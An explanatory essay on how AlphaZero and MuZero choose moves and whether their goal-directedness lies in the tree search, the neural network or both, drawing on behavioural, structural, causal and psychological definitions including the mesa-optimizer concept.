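# Where goal-directedness resides in AlphaZero, MuZero and similar game-playing systems

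## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2017 and followed it in 2019 with MuZero, which plays the same three games and 57 Atari video games without a programmed copy of their rules. Both programs learned the board games by playing against themselves, and both play them at a superhuman level. Each program combines a neural network that gives a quick estimate of a position with a search that tries out continuations and compares them. It is natural to describe the programs as trying to win, but that goal could belong to the search, the network, or only the system they make up together.

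The division into search and evaluation is much older than AlphaZero and MuZero. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function gives each position a number for how good it is. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also had this design. People wrote the evaluation functions of such programs largely by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, lists the features used in Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. They include piece values, pawn structure, king safety and many others, each with its own weight. AlphaZero has none of these hand-written features. Its network started from random weights,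 and the researchers supplied no chess knowledge except the rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

The 2016 version of Stockfish evaluates positions using rules that anyone can read in its code. A trained network contains no such rules, which is a large part of why it is hard to say where AlphaZero's goal is.

### The network's two outputs

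AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and computes two outputs in a single pass. The first, usually called the policy network, gives every legal move a probability. The second, called the value network, estimates the expected result of the game. Despite these names, both are parts of the same network.

The input for chess covers the last eight board positions, along with castling rights, repetitions and the move count. The policy output gives a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The value output is one number between −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) and +1 (a certain win).

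AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, estimated the probability of winning, which was enough because the version of Go it played has no draws. AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A certain draw therefore gets the same value as a position in which the side to move wins half the time and loses half the time. If AlphaZero's goal is whatever its value network estimates, then the goal is this average, and "winning" is a slightly imprecise word for it.

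The network is not programmed to try out moves during a forward pass. Whether it learns to do something similar in training is an empirical question.

### One simulation

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Older programs that used this method evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero uses the value network's estimate instead.

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each simulation is one pass from the root down to a new position and back up. For each move, the search stores three numbers: the count of simulations that went through it (n), the average result of those simulations (Q), and the probability that the policy network gave it (P, the prior).

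It begins with selection. At the root, the program computes a score for each legal move and follows the move with the highest score. It does the same in the position that results, and so on down, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree. The score is:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of visits to the position where the move is being chosen, c is a constant, and Q is the search's estimate of the move's value so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior, shrinks as the move is visited, and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

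In the published rule, from the MuZero paper *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), c grows with the logarithm of N, but so slowly that it rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over a search of 800 simulations. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an extension of MuZero, uses a constant c, which makes little difference.

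Next comes expansion. The program adds the new position to the tree, with an entry for each move available there, and every entry starts with zero visits and a Q of zero. Evaluation happens in the same stroke: one pass of the network on the new position supplies the priors for those moves and a value for the position. (Schrittwieser and colleagues count expansion and evaluation as a single stage for this reason.)

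The last step is backup. The program carries the value back along the path to the root. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its average takes in the new result:

new Q = (n × Q + value) / (n + 1)

In a two-player game, the sign of the value flips from one level of the search tree to the next, because what is good for one side is bad for the other. The search therefore uses the same rule and network to look for strong replies by the opponent as it does to look for strong moves for its own side.

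After a fixed number of simulations, or when time runs out, the program plays the most-visited move at the root. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. In matches, it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly five million a minute, while Stockfish examined 70 million a second.

Older programs such as Stockfish and Deep Blue used minimax search, which assumes the best reply at every turn and passes a single evaluation up to the root. AlphaZero's Q instead averages over everything the search tried below a move, including weak replies. Silver and colleagues argue that this suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel in an average, while minimax carries the largest error to the root. The average gets closer to the minimax value as the search goes on, because better replies get more of the visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that in two-player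 games this type of search converges on the minimax value in the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a position offers two moves, A and B, and the policy network gives A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3. Every simulation through A returns 0 and every simulation through B returns 0.5, though real results vary between visits. Let c be 1, and let N count the visits to the root, starting at 1, so that N equals the number of the current simulation.

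| Simulation | Visits to A so far | Score of A | Visits to B so far | Score of B | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.300 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.424 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0.404 | 0 | 0.520 | B |
| 4 | 2 | 0.467 | 1 | 0.800 | B |
| 5 | 2 | 0.522 | 2 | 0.724 | B |
| 6 | 2 | 0.572 | 3 | 0.684 | B |
| 7 | 2 | 0.617 | 4 | 0.659 | B |
| 8 | 2 | 0.660 | 5 | 0.641 | A |
| 9 | 3 | 0.525 | 5 | 0.650 | B |
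| 10 | 3 | 0.553 | 6 | 0.636 | B |

The first two simulations go to A because of the prior alone. The third goes to B, although the search has no information about B yet, because A's bonus has shrunk after two visits and B's has not. This simulation returns 0.5, which raises B's score sharply, and B has more visits than A from the fifth simulation on. The search returns to A once, at the eighth simulation, because A's bonus has grown back, and the result is again 0. The search ends with 7 visits to B and 3 to A, so the program plays B, although the policy network gave A more than twice the probability. If the search continued to 800 simulations, A's share of visits would fall to about 5%.

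So the search can overrule the network's first guess, but how easily it does so depends on that guess. Suppose the priors are 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, and A returns 0.2 instead of 0. B is still much the better move, but the search follows A for 581 simulations before it tries B. The remaining 219 of the 800 simulations all go to B, and the program plays A because it has more visits. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, which gives neglected moves some chance of a visit.

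### What the network learns from

The network learns from games the program plays against itself. To keep these games varied, the program picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visit count. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million such games in nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

Each position from these games supplies two training targets. The policy network's target is the search's visit counts, as shares of the total. The value network's target is the result of the game: −1, 0 or +1. Silver and colleagues combine them in one formula, the loss, which training adjusts the network to reduce:

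loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

The result of the game is z, and v is the value network's estimate of it. For each move a, π(a) is its share of the search's visits and p(a) is the probability the policy network gives it. In the worked example, the visit shares are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, while the network's probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The policy part of the loss is 0.95. It would fall to its minimum, 0.61, if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares. Training pushes them towards that match, so the next search from a similar position starts with a prior that already favours B.

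The result of the game does not appear in the policy's part of the formula. If the search visited a move most, the policy network is trained to favor that move even if it lost the game. Winning affects the policy network only indirectly, because the search it copies uses estimates of who will win. The value network learns directly from results, but only those of the program's games against itself. It therefore estimates how the game would end if the program played both sides, which may differ from the result of perfect play or of play against a particular opponent.

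For tasks other than board games MuZero needs a different value target, since an Atari game can last half an hour and produces points all along the way. It uses what reinforcement learning researchers call an n-step return. In Atari this is the sum of the points from the next ten steps, plus the search's own estimate of everything after that, with later amounts discounted slightly:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

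Each u is the reward at one step, γ is the discount (0.997 in Atari) and ν is the search's estimate. This target therefore trains the value network partly on the program's own estimate from a later step. In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero's target is the final result, as in AlphaZero.

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three uses of search in MuZero. The search produces the targets for the policy network, chooses the moves in the training games, and chooses the moves when the finished program plays. After training, the network can still play without search, though less well, using a policy it learned from the results of many earlier searches.

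### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over (Schrittwieser et al.). MuZero replaces the rules in all three uses with a learned model, which it trains together with the policy and the value.

MuZero's network consists of three functions. The representation function turns the recent positions of the real game into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move and computes the next hidden state and the predicted reward for that step. The prediction function computes a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

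A MuZero simulation follows the same steps as an AlphaZero simulation and selects moves using the same kind of score, but it uses hidden states in place of positions. The representation function runs once, at the root. When a simulation reaches a move that the tree does not yet contain, the dynamics function computes the next hidden state, the prediction function evaluates it, and the simulation backs up the result.

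To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and applies the dynamics function five times, using the moves that the players made. At each step the loss compares the predicted policy and value with the visit counts and results from the real game, and in Atari it compares the predicted rewards as well. The hidden state is trained only to support these predictions, which are what the search uses. It doesn't have to match the real board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

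Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceed it in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations a move. This is strong evidence that the model works well on positions the search normally reaches, but weaker evidence about its accuracy on positions unlike those in training.

In AlphaZero, the hand-written and learned parts are fairly easy to separate, because people wrote the search and the rules, and training produced the network. In MuZero, people wrote only the search's scoring rule, averages and counts, and the network produces everything that the averages and counts refer to.

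### Finished games inside the search

This difference is most relevant to the question of the goal when a simulation reaches the end of a game. In AlphaZero, the programmed rules recognise checkmate or a draw, the search stops there, and the backup uses the true result instead of the value network's estimate. Silver and colleagues state this in their list of the knowledge that AlphaZero has, and Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it the same way.

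MuZero's search uses the network's value even after a game has ended, and it can continue past a checkmate into hidden states that correspond to no legal position. Training therefore treats a finished game as a state that leads only to itself, so that the network should keep predicting the same result however far the search continues. MuZero excludes illegal moves at the root, where it has access to the real game. Below the root, it relies on the network having learned to give them almost no probability.

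If the value network in both programs returned 0 for every position, AlphaZero's search would still find a checkmate within its reach, because simulations that reached it would return a real +1, and visits would accumulate on the moves leading to it. MuZero's search would have no way to distinguish a winning move from a losing one. A small part of the goal is therefore programmed into AlphaZero's search, but none of it into MuZero's. How much that part contributes depends on how many simulations reach the end of a game. In a chess opening practically none do, so AlphaZero's search depends on the value network almost as completely as MuZero's does.

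### Leela Chess Zero

Outside researchers cannot examine AlphaZero's internals. According to Chess.com's page *Leela Chess Zero*, nobody can buy or license the program. Researchers can instead study Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), a free, open-source chess program that volunteers began publishing in January 2018, led by the Stockfish developer Gary Linscott. The project adapted an earlier Go program, Leela Zero, and volunteers donate the computing power for its training games. *Road to Perfection* (2021) describes Leela as a reproduction of AlphaZero for chess. According to the study, Leela has the same architecture with a policy output and a value output, uses the policy as the prior in its tree search, and passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020.

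AlphaZero's value output is a single number, but Leela's network now gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains. It can therefore distinguish a near-certain draw from a position where each side is equally likely to win. The search still uses a single Q, though, and the simplest conversion, the probability of a win minus that of a loss, gives both positions the same value.

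Leela Chess Zero's engine overview describes the search and the network as separate components, with several search algorithms to choose from. With the "policyhead" setting, the program builds no search tree and instead evaluates the current position once and plays the move with the highest policy value. Researchers can therefore keep the network and change or remove the search. They can also use tools such as lczerolens, a software library for interpreting Leela's networks. Most later research on how such networks work inside uses Leela for these reasons. The findings apply to AlphaZero because the two programs share a design, but they are less certain where the programs differ.

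## What counts as being goal-directed

Whether the goal of winning belongs to AlphaZero's search, its network or both depends on how the program works and on what it means to have a goal. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use at least five definitions of goal-directedness, and even a very simple program can meet some of them but not others.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax to find the best move from the current position and the rules. The other looks up its move in a table of every position that can arise in the game, of which there are fewer than 5,500. The two programs play identically, but Shah's intuition is that the minimax player is trying to win and the table player is not.

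He supports this by changing the rules so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The minimax player still plays perfectly once it is given the new rule, but the table player keeps completing lines and loses to any halfway competent opponent.

### Predicting moves from a goal

The behavioural definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls it the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as the claim that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A weak chess player cannot guess AlphaZero's next move but can be confident that it will win the game, even without knowing anything about networks or search. To apply the definition to a game program, a researcher would collect its moves and check whether assuming that it picks moves that help it win predicts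 them better than other assumptions, such as that it plays at random.

The two tic-tac-toe players do equally well on this check as long as the rules stay the same. For Shah, the goal should also predict what the system does in circumstances new to it. This is still a condition on behaviour, but it covers much more behaviour, and the table player fails it.

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. The calculation starts from a candidate goal, written as a utility U for each outcome. It then builds a family of model players that pursue this goal with different degrees of reliability. For a single choice, a model player takes action a with probability

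p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. With β at 0 the model player chooses at random, and with a very large β it almost always takes the best action. The researcher finds the β that best fits the real system and compares the model's predictions with random guessing among the k available actions:

score = average of log p(a) − log(1/k)

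The average is over the actions the real system takes. A system can pursue a goal badly and still get a positive score, because the family includes poor players as well as perfect ones.

The standard example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

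The same calculation works for the example in the previous section, where move A was worth 0, move B was worth 0.5, and the policy network gave A a probability of 0.7. A program that picked its move at random from the network's probabilities would score 0.08. A program that picked from the search's visit shares, which put 0.7 on B, would also score 0.08, even though it would favour the better move and the first program would favour the worse one. The scores match because MacDermott and colleagues count reliably bad play as just as goal-directed as reliably good play, since neither is likely to be an accident. They mention that giving worse-than-random play a negative score would separate the two. Playing the most visited move every time scores the maximum, 0.69.

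A single choice between two moves is too easy to fit, because for any mixture of the two, some β reproduces it exactly. The score becomes informative when one β has to fit the choices in many positions.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the measure that matter for chess. The score depends heavily on the choice of target. Any program that always plays the same move in the same position is perfectly directed towards the goal of playing those moves, so Shah's table player gets the top score when the target is following its table. A sensible target for a game program is the result of the game. The score also describes only the situations the system gets into. Two chess programs that differ only in their first move would spend the rest of the game in different positions and could get very different scores.

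Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of goal-directedness. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in a small grid from one square to four, the optimal policy's score fell because more policies would have done well. Beating an opponent who moves at random is likewise weak evidence that a chess program is trying to win. They also warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems, and chess is far larger than their grid.

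Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, have deeper doubts. They imagine a mouse in a grid where every path leads to the same black hole. The mouse's movements cannot show whether it is seeking the black hole, because random movement would also take it there. Likewise, if every legal move in a chess position leads to a draw, a program's choice of move cannot show whether it is seeking a draw. They also object that the measure treats the system as a single agent in an environment that does not respond to it, whereas two mice after the same cheese have to reason about each other. For a chess program, a researcher can get around this by fixing the opponent, but the score then describes play against that opponent only.

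Similar goals, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin, are hard to tell apart. In chess, "win as often as possible" and "get the best average result" favour the same move in most positions. They differ when the choice is between a guaranteed draw and an even gamble between winning and losing. The first goal favours the gamble, since only the gamble offers a chance of winning, but AlphaZero's value network rates the two options the same.

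Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This is less of a problem for board games than for mice, since the rules define winning and anyone can check the result. But the researcher still has to choose between "win" and "best average result" as the goal.

### Searching over options

The structural definition depends on how a system works internally, not on how it behaves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search, and the optimizing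 was done by the person who designed it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates a system's purpose from its goal. Every trained network has a purpose, which is whatever training adjusted it to do, but it has a goal only if it does some optimizing of its own, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. A model that learns the right output for each input separately, like a table, can never be one. So a player that runs minimax search has a goal in this sense, while a player that looks up its moves in a table does not, however well it plays.

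To apply the definition to a game program, a researcher would look for a set of candidate moves or continuations, a score for each, and a step that uses the scores to choose. In AlphaZero's search, all three are visible in the code, and Hubinger and colleagues give hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search as an example of an optimizer that people built on purpose. In the network, a researcher would have to find them among the learned weights. Hubinger and colleagues thought that tic-tac-toe was simple enough for a network to play perfectly from rules of thumb. They conjectured in 2019 that chess was not, and that a network trained to play it well without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

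They acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to say whether a given network is one. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, while admitting that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Shah says the same about search and goal-directedness. A program that searches through its possible actions for one whose name starts with the letter A hardly has a goal. Humans have goals, but nobody has found a single objective in the brain that people use to choose their actions.

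Someone replying to Shah objected that the letter-A program is a trick, since it scores the names of actions instead of their effects. Excluding such programs seems reasonable, and would clearly not rule out a chess program that compares moves by their likely results.

### Consequences and habits

Psychologists needed a definition of goal-directed action that they could test on animals, which cannot explain what they want. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine with the formal version, in which a goal-directed action is based on both knowledge of what the action causes and the value of that outcome. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* adds that the outcome has to be desirable at the moment of choice. The alternative is a habit, which a familiar situation triggers more or less automatically.

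A separate experiment tests each half of the definition. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the one for knowledge of consequences. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then gives it the food whether or not it presses. An animal that has learned the connection between pressing and food, and keeps that knowledge up to date, presses less.

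To test for value, experimenters change the food instead. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward and then received the reward together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they returned to the lever, animals that had not practiced too much pressed it less. Adams gave no reward during this final test, so the animals could not learn from new results that pressing had become a bad idea. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with their new feelings about the food. The equivalent for a game program is to keep the network's weights fixed while changing the game.

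According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action counts as goal-directed only if it responds to both kinds of change. Shah's minimax player responds to both if it receives the new rules, while his table player responds to neither.

Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between model-based and model-free methods. Model-based methods use a model of the environment to predict what actions will do, while model-free methods learn values or actions directly from experience. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare goal-directed behaviour to the first and habits to the second. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) quotes their summary, in which antecedent stimuli control habits and consequences control goal-directed behaviour. On this view, AlphaZero's search, which uses the programmed rules of the game, looks goal-directed,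 and its network looks like a very good set of habits.

Shah disagreed in a reply to that post. He thinks AlphaZero still seems fairly goal-directed without its tree search, and that habit and goal-directedness are two ends of a smooth spectrum. His own test gives this view some support, because a network that plays well in positions it has never seen does something his table player can't. But that doesn't show the network would also cope with a reversed win condition.

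The causal definition generalises the test used in the animal experiments. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm, which would set a different price if its customers became more price-sensitive, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

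Their main example is another mouse, this time on ice. It can go left or right, it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by choosing left it is 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, with only a 0.1 chance of being on the right, the two numbers swap. They also swap if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that learns of either change and switches to going left is an agent. One that keeps going right is not, even though going right used to be the best choice.

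The change has to happen, and the mouse has to know about it, for instance from repeated trials, before the mouse settles on a policy. A network settles on its policy during training. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that most trained reinforcement learning policies are not agents by their definition, because they would act differently only if someone retrained them. They do count the training process as an agent. Similarly, they say a thermostat would not adapt if the heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known.

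By this reasoning, Shah's table player is an agent only when taken together with whoever filled in the table. A comment on his post made a similar point. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the behaviour in the table, but added that the goal need not be inside the system. AlphaZero's network is likewise the product of a goal-directed process rather than an agent itself. The search is a less clear case, because it works out its choice afresh at every move and a programmer can change the rules it uses without retraining.

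### Perfect play from a table

Chess has a real counterpart to Shah's imaginary table player. Endgame tablebases are databases that give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

Programmers build chess endgame tables backwards from checkmate. They list every position with a given set of pieces and mark the checkmates as lost for the side to move. They then mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if it has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Many tables also record how many moves a win takes.

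To play from such a table, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks the quickest win. If there is no win it picks a draw, and if there is no draw it picks the slowest loss. The distance to the win matters because a program that could look up only whether a position was won might move from one won position to another forever without giving checkmate.

This program never makes a move that throws away a win or a draw, so no player fits the description "trying to win" better. It is goal-directed by the behavioural definition and would score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. By the causal definition, it is no more an agent than the rock in the pipe, because if knights moved differently, it would go on using its stored results even though they would be wrong.

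The program would do no better if the goal were reversed, so that the player who gets checkmated wins. Choosing positions marked as lost instead of won would not work, because those marks assume an opponent who is trying to give checkmate, and this opponent is trying to avoid it. Somebody would have to rebuild the table from the new results. The psychological definition therefore gives the same answer as the causal one.

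Under the structural definition, whether the program has a goal depends on what its table stores. If the table stored the best move for each position, nothing inside the program would compare options, and it would be like Shah's table player. A program whose table stores results instead gives each legal move an explicit score and takes the highest, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' wording, though it searches only one move deep. This distinction seems odd because the two kinds of table can produce exactly the same moves. A natural response is to treat search as a matter of degree and say that nearly all the optimizing took place when the programmers built the table.

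AlphaZero's network cannot be a lookup table like the endgame tables, because chess has far too many positions. It has to produce outputs for positions that never came up in training. So we can't infer from the endgame tables' perfect play what sort of process leads to good play in the rest of the game.

### The dispute over behaviour and structure

In 2020, researchers on an AI safety forum argued over whether goal-directedness is a property of what a system does or of how it works inside. The argument for defining it by behaviour was that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed to learn how safe and capable it will be, and these depend only on what it does. On this view, two systems that would behave identically in every possible environment should count as equally goal-directed, even if one of them is a giant lookup table. Examining a system's internal workings would still be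 a practical way to predict its behaviour.

Supporters of this position can still agree with Shah that his two players differ, because "every possible environment" includes tic-tac-toe with the reversed rule.

One critic compared goal-directedness to anger. Anger helps predict whether a person will throw a punch, but angry people often don't, and people can pretend to be angry. A purely behavioural definition of anger would therefore miss much of what the word means. Another objection was that goals cause behaviour, so defining them by behaviour gets cause and effect backwards.

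The critic also used AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The full program searches through many possible games and selects moves that do well in many of them. Its value network does only part of this, but still plays Go very well on its own. It would be hard to tell from watching the two play that they choose moves by different processes, but knowing this helps predict how each will handle positions nobody has seen it play.

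This seems right about ordinary games, but some experiments would reveal the difference. Given ten times as much time per move, the full program can examine many more continuations and will usually play better, while the network's output stays the same. This is behavioural evidence, but a researcher would need to suspect a search to think of the experiment.

The two sides were closer by the end. The supporter of the behavioural definition conceded that the argument from safety and capability probably failed, but still wanted to classify systems with the same complete behaviour the same way. The critic thought pairs of such systems were too unrealistic to guide a definition, because a table that matched a generally intelligent system would have to be impossibly large. Such pairs do exist for tic-tac-toe and chess endgames, which makes games an unusual case in this debate.

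*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* keeps both the behavioural and the mechanistic sense, and accepts that a system can be goal-directed in one but not the other. In the theory of computation, for example, a deterministic machine has one possible next step at each point, while a non-deterministic machine can have several. A deterministic machine that imitates a non-deterministic one is non-deterministic in its behaviour and deterministic in its mechanism, and there is no need to decide which it "really" is.

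Recent work on AI systems in general also uses both kinds of evidence. *Position* (2026) argues for behavioural tests as a way to find patterns that researchers can then explain by examining the mechanism. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions against relying on behaviour alone, because a capable system may behave well for reasons other than having the intended goal. A chess program, for example, can play winning moves because it compares outcomes or because it has learned which moves usually win.

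### Four tests for a game program

These definitions suggest four tests, which a researcher can apply separately to the search, the network and the two together. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store them.

One test is whether the program still plays well in positions it could not have met in training. A table of remembered moves would not cover these positions, so good play is evidence against pure memorisation. But good play does not show that the program looks ahead, since general rules of thumb also work in new positions. The test is stronger in positions where the usual rules of thumb suggest the wrong move.

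Another test is how the program responds to changed rules. The researcher changes what the moves do, keeps the aim of the game the same, and doesn't retrain the program. This is the chess version of giving the animal food whether or not it presses the lever, and of the slippery ice example from Kenton and colleagues. The program needs some way to receive the new rules. In AlphaZero, a programmer can edit the rules inside the search, but the network has no input that describes them.

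To test the response to a changed goal, the researcher keeps the moves the same and changes which result counts as good, again without retraining. Shah's reversed tic-tac-toe is an example. He describes it as a change of rules, but the moves are the same and only the value of three in a row is different. Failure on this test is easy to misread. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that psychologists can mistake goal-directed actions for habits when an experiment does not reduce the value of an outcome enough. Similarly, a network that keeps playing for checkmate may be acting out of habit, or it may never have received the information that checkmate is now bad.

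The remaining test, which comes from the structural definition, is whether the program internally compares outcomes. The researcher looks inside the program for representations of possible moves or continuations and for estimates of how good each one is. The researcher also has to change the estimates and see whether the program then chooses a different move, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

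## The tree search as the agent

The comparison of outcomes in AlphaZero is easy to find, because DeepMind's programmers wrote it into the tree search. This suggests a simple argument that the goal-directedness is in the search and the networks only supply it with information. Being goal-directed means choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes against a goal, and in AlphaZero and MuZero only the search does this explicitly.

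If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. But the numbers the search compares come almost entirely from the networks, so it matters how much the search itself contributes to the choice.

### Why comparison might be enough

One reason to define goals by internal comparison is that behaviour alone is too easy to describe in terms of goals. Judged by behaviour alone, Shah's table player is perfectly directed towards following its table, and Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick has an objective of this kind. Requiring an internal comparison excludes both the table player and the brick.

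The definition also helps with prediction. If a system computes its actions from an objective, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations, because it uses the objective in every choice. They compare this to the difference between plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected, and humans, who also make plans and so can do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers.

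The second premise is easy to defend because nobody programmed such a comparison into the network. It does need the word "openly", though, because researchers have found signs of learned look-ahead inside chess networks.

A toy game from Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, shows how much a comparison can add. The game has one player. Going left at the start ends the game with 1 point. Going right leads to a second position, where left gives −3 points and right gives 2. Suppose the network knows nothing, so it gives both moves a probability of 0.5 and every unfinished position a value of 0. A program that judged the first move by the average of what follows would value going right at

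(−3 + 2) / 2 = −0.5

and would go left. Frankston and Howard's search works backwards from the end of the game instead. In the second position, it puts 99.6% of the probability on the move that gives 2 points, so going right at the start is worth about 1.98. With 1,003 simulations, the search gives the correct first move a probability of 98.4%. AlphaZero's own search would reach the same answer more gradually, as its visits moved to the better branch.

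Search can also choose better moves than either a trained policy network or a trained value network would support. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) examines AlphaZero on a game small enough to work out the true value of every position. With search, AlphaZero quickly learned to play optimally. The policy network alone played worse, and the value network misjudged many positions, some by a lot. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) adds that the two networks' outputs contradict each other in many positions.

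This is good evidence that the search contributes to the system's play, but search has an advantage in small games because it often reaches finished games, as in the toy example. It almost never reaches one from a chess opening.

### A search that would pursue any goal

The neutrality objection is that the search procedure has no goal of its own. MuZero uses the same kind of search to win at Go and to collect points in the Atari game Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat a win, a draw and a loss as rewards of 1, 0 and −1 on the last move, so the search handles a game of chess like an Atari game whose only reward comes at the end. Nothing in the selection rule or the averaging refers to winning. If a programmer reversed the sign of every result, the search would look for ways to lose just as efficiently. Shah's program that prefers actions starting with the letter A could use the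 same search.

AlphaZero's search switches sides at every level of the tree, looking for White's best move and then for Black's. If the search were an agent trying to win, it would be hard to say which side it was trying to win for. The program plays for a particular side only because that side has to move at the root.

A defender of the search can reply that all this concerns the procedure, while the thing that plays chess is a particular run of it with particular numbers. Human planning is also neutral between goals, since people can plan a shopping trip or a burglary, but we don't conclude that planning has nothing to do with having goals.

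This reply seems right, but it weakens the claim considerably, because the goal now belongs to the search together with whatever supplies its numbers. Without the network, AlphaZero's search has an explicit objective only for finished games, and MuZero's has none. Hubinger and colleagues also use "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network that runs an optimization process, and warn that it does not mean a small agent somewhere inside the network. By the same reasoning, the optimizer in AlphaZero would be the whole program rather than one part of it.

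The neutrality objection therefore refutes the claim that the goal is in the search alone, but not the weaker claim that AlphaZero compares its options and makes its choice in the search.

### How the networks steer the search

A different objection to that weaker claim is that the networks largely determine which lines the search examines and how it judges them. A post on an AI safety forum, *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, treats AlphaGo's value network and simulated games as the parts that estimate consequences, and its policy network as a pattern-matcher that only recognises which moves are normal in a position. The author was surprised that adding the pattern-matcher made AlphaGo much stronger, since comparing consequences was supposed to be the source of its strength.

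The most popular explanation in the replies was that the policy network saves time. A Go board has 361 points, so running the value network on the result of every move could take hundreds of passes, while the policy network needs only one. In an example from the AlphaGo paper, the policy network gave the best move a probability of about 35%, compared with 1 in 361 for a random guess. A commenter used this to estimate a 120-fold saving. The estimate is based on only one position, and the commenter later noticed that AlphaGo without its main policy network still had a simpler one to guide it.

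The author preferred another explanation, though with little confidence. The value network slightly overrates some positions, and a search for high values will tend to find those positions.

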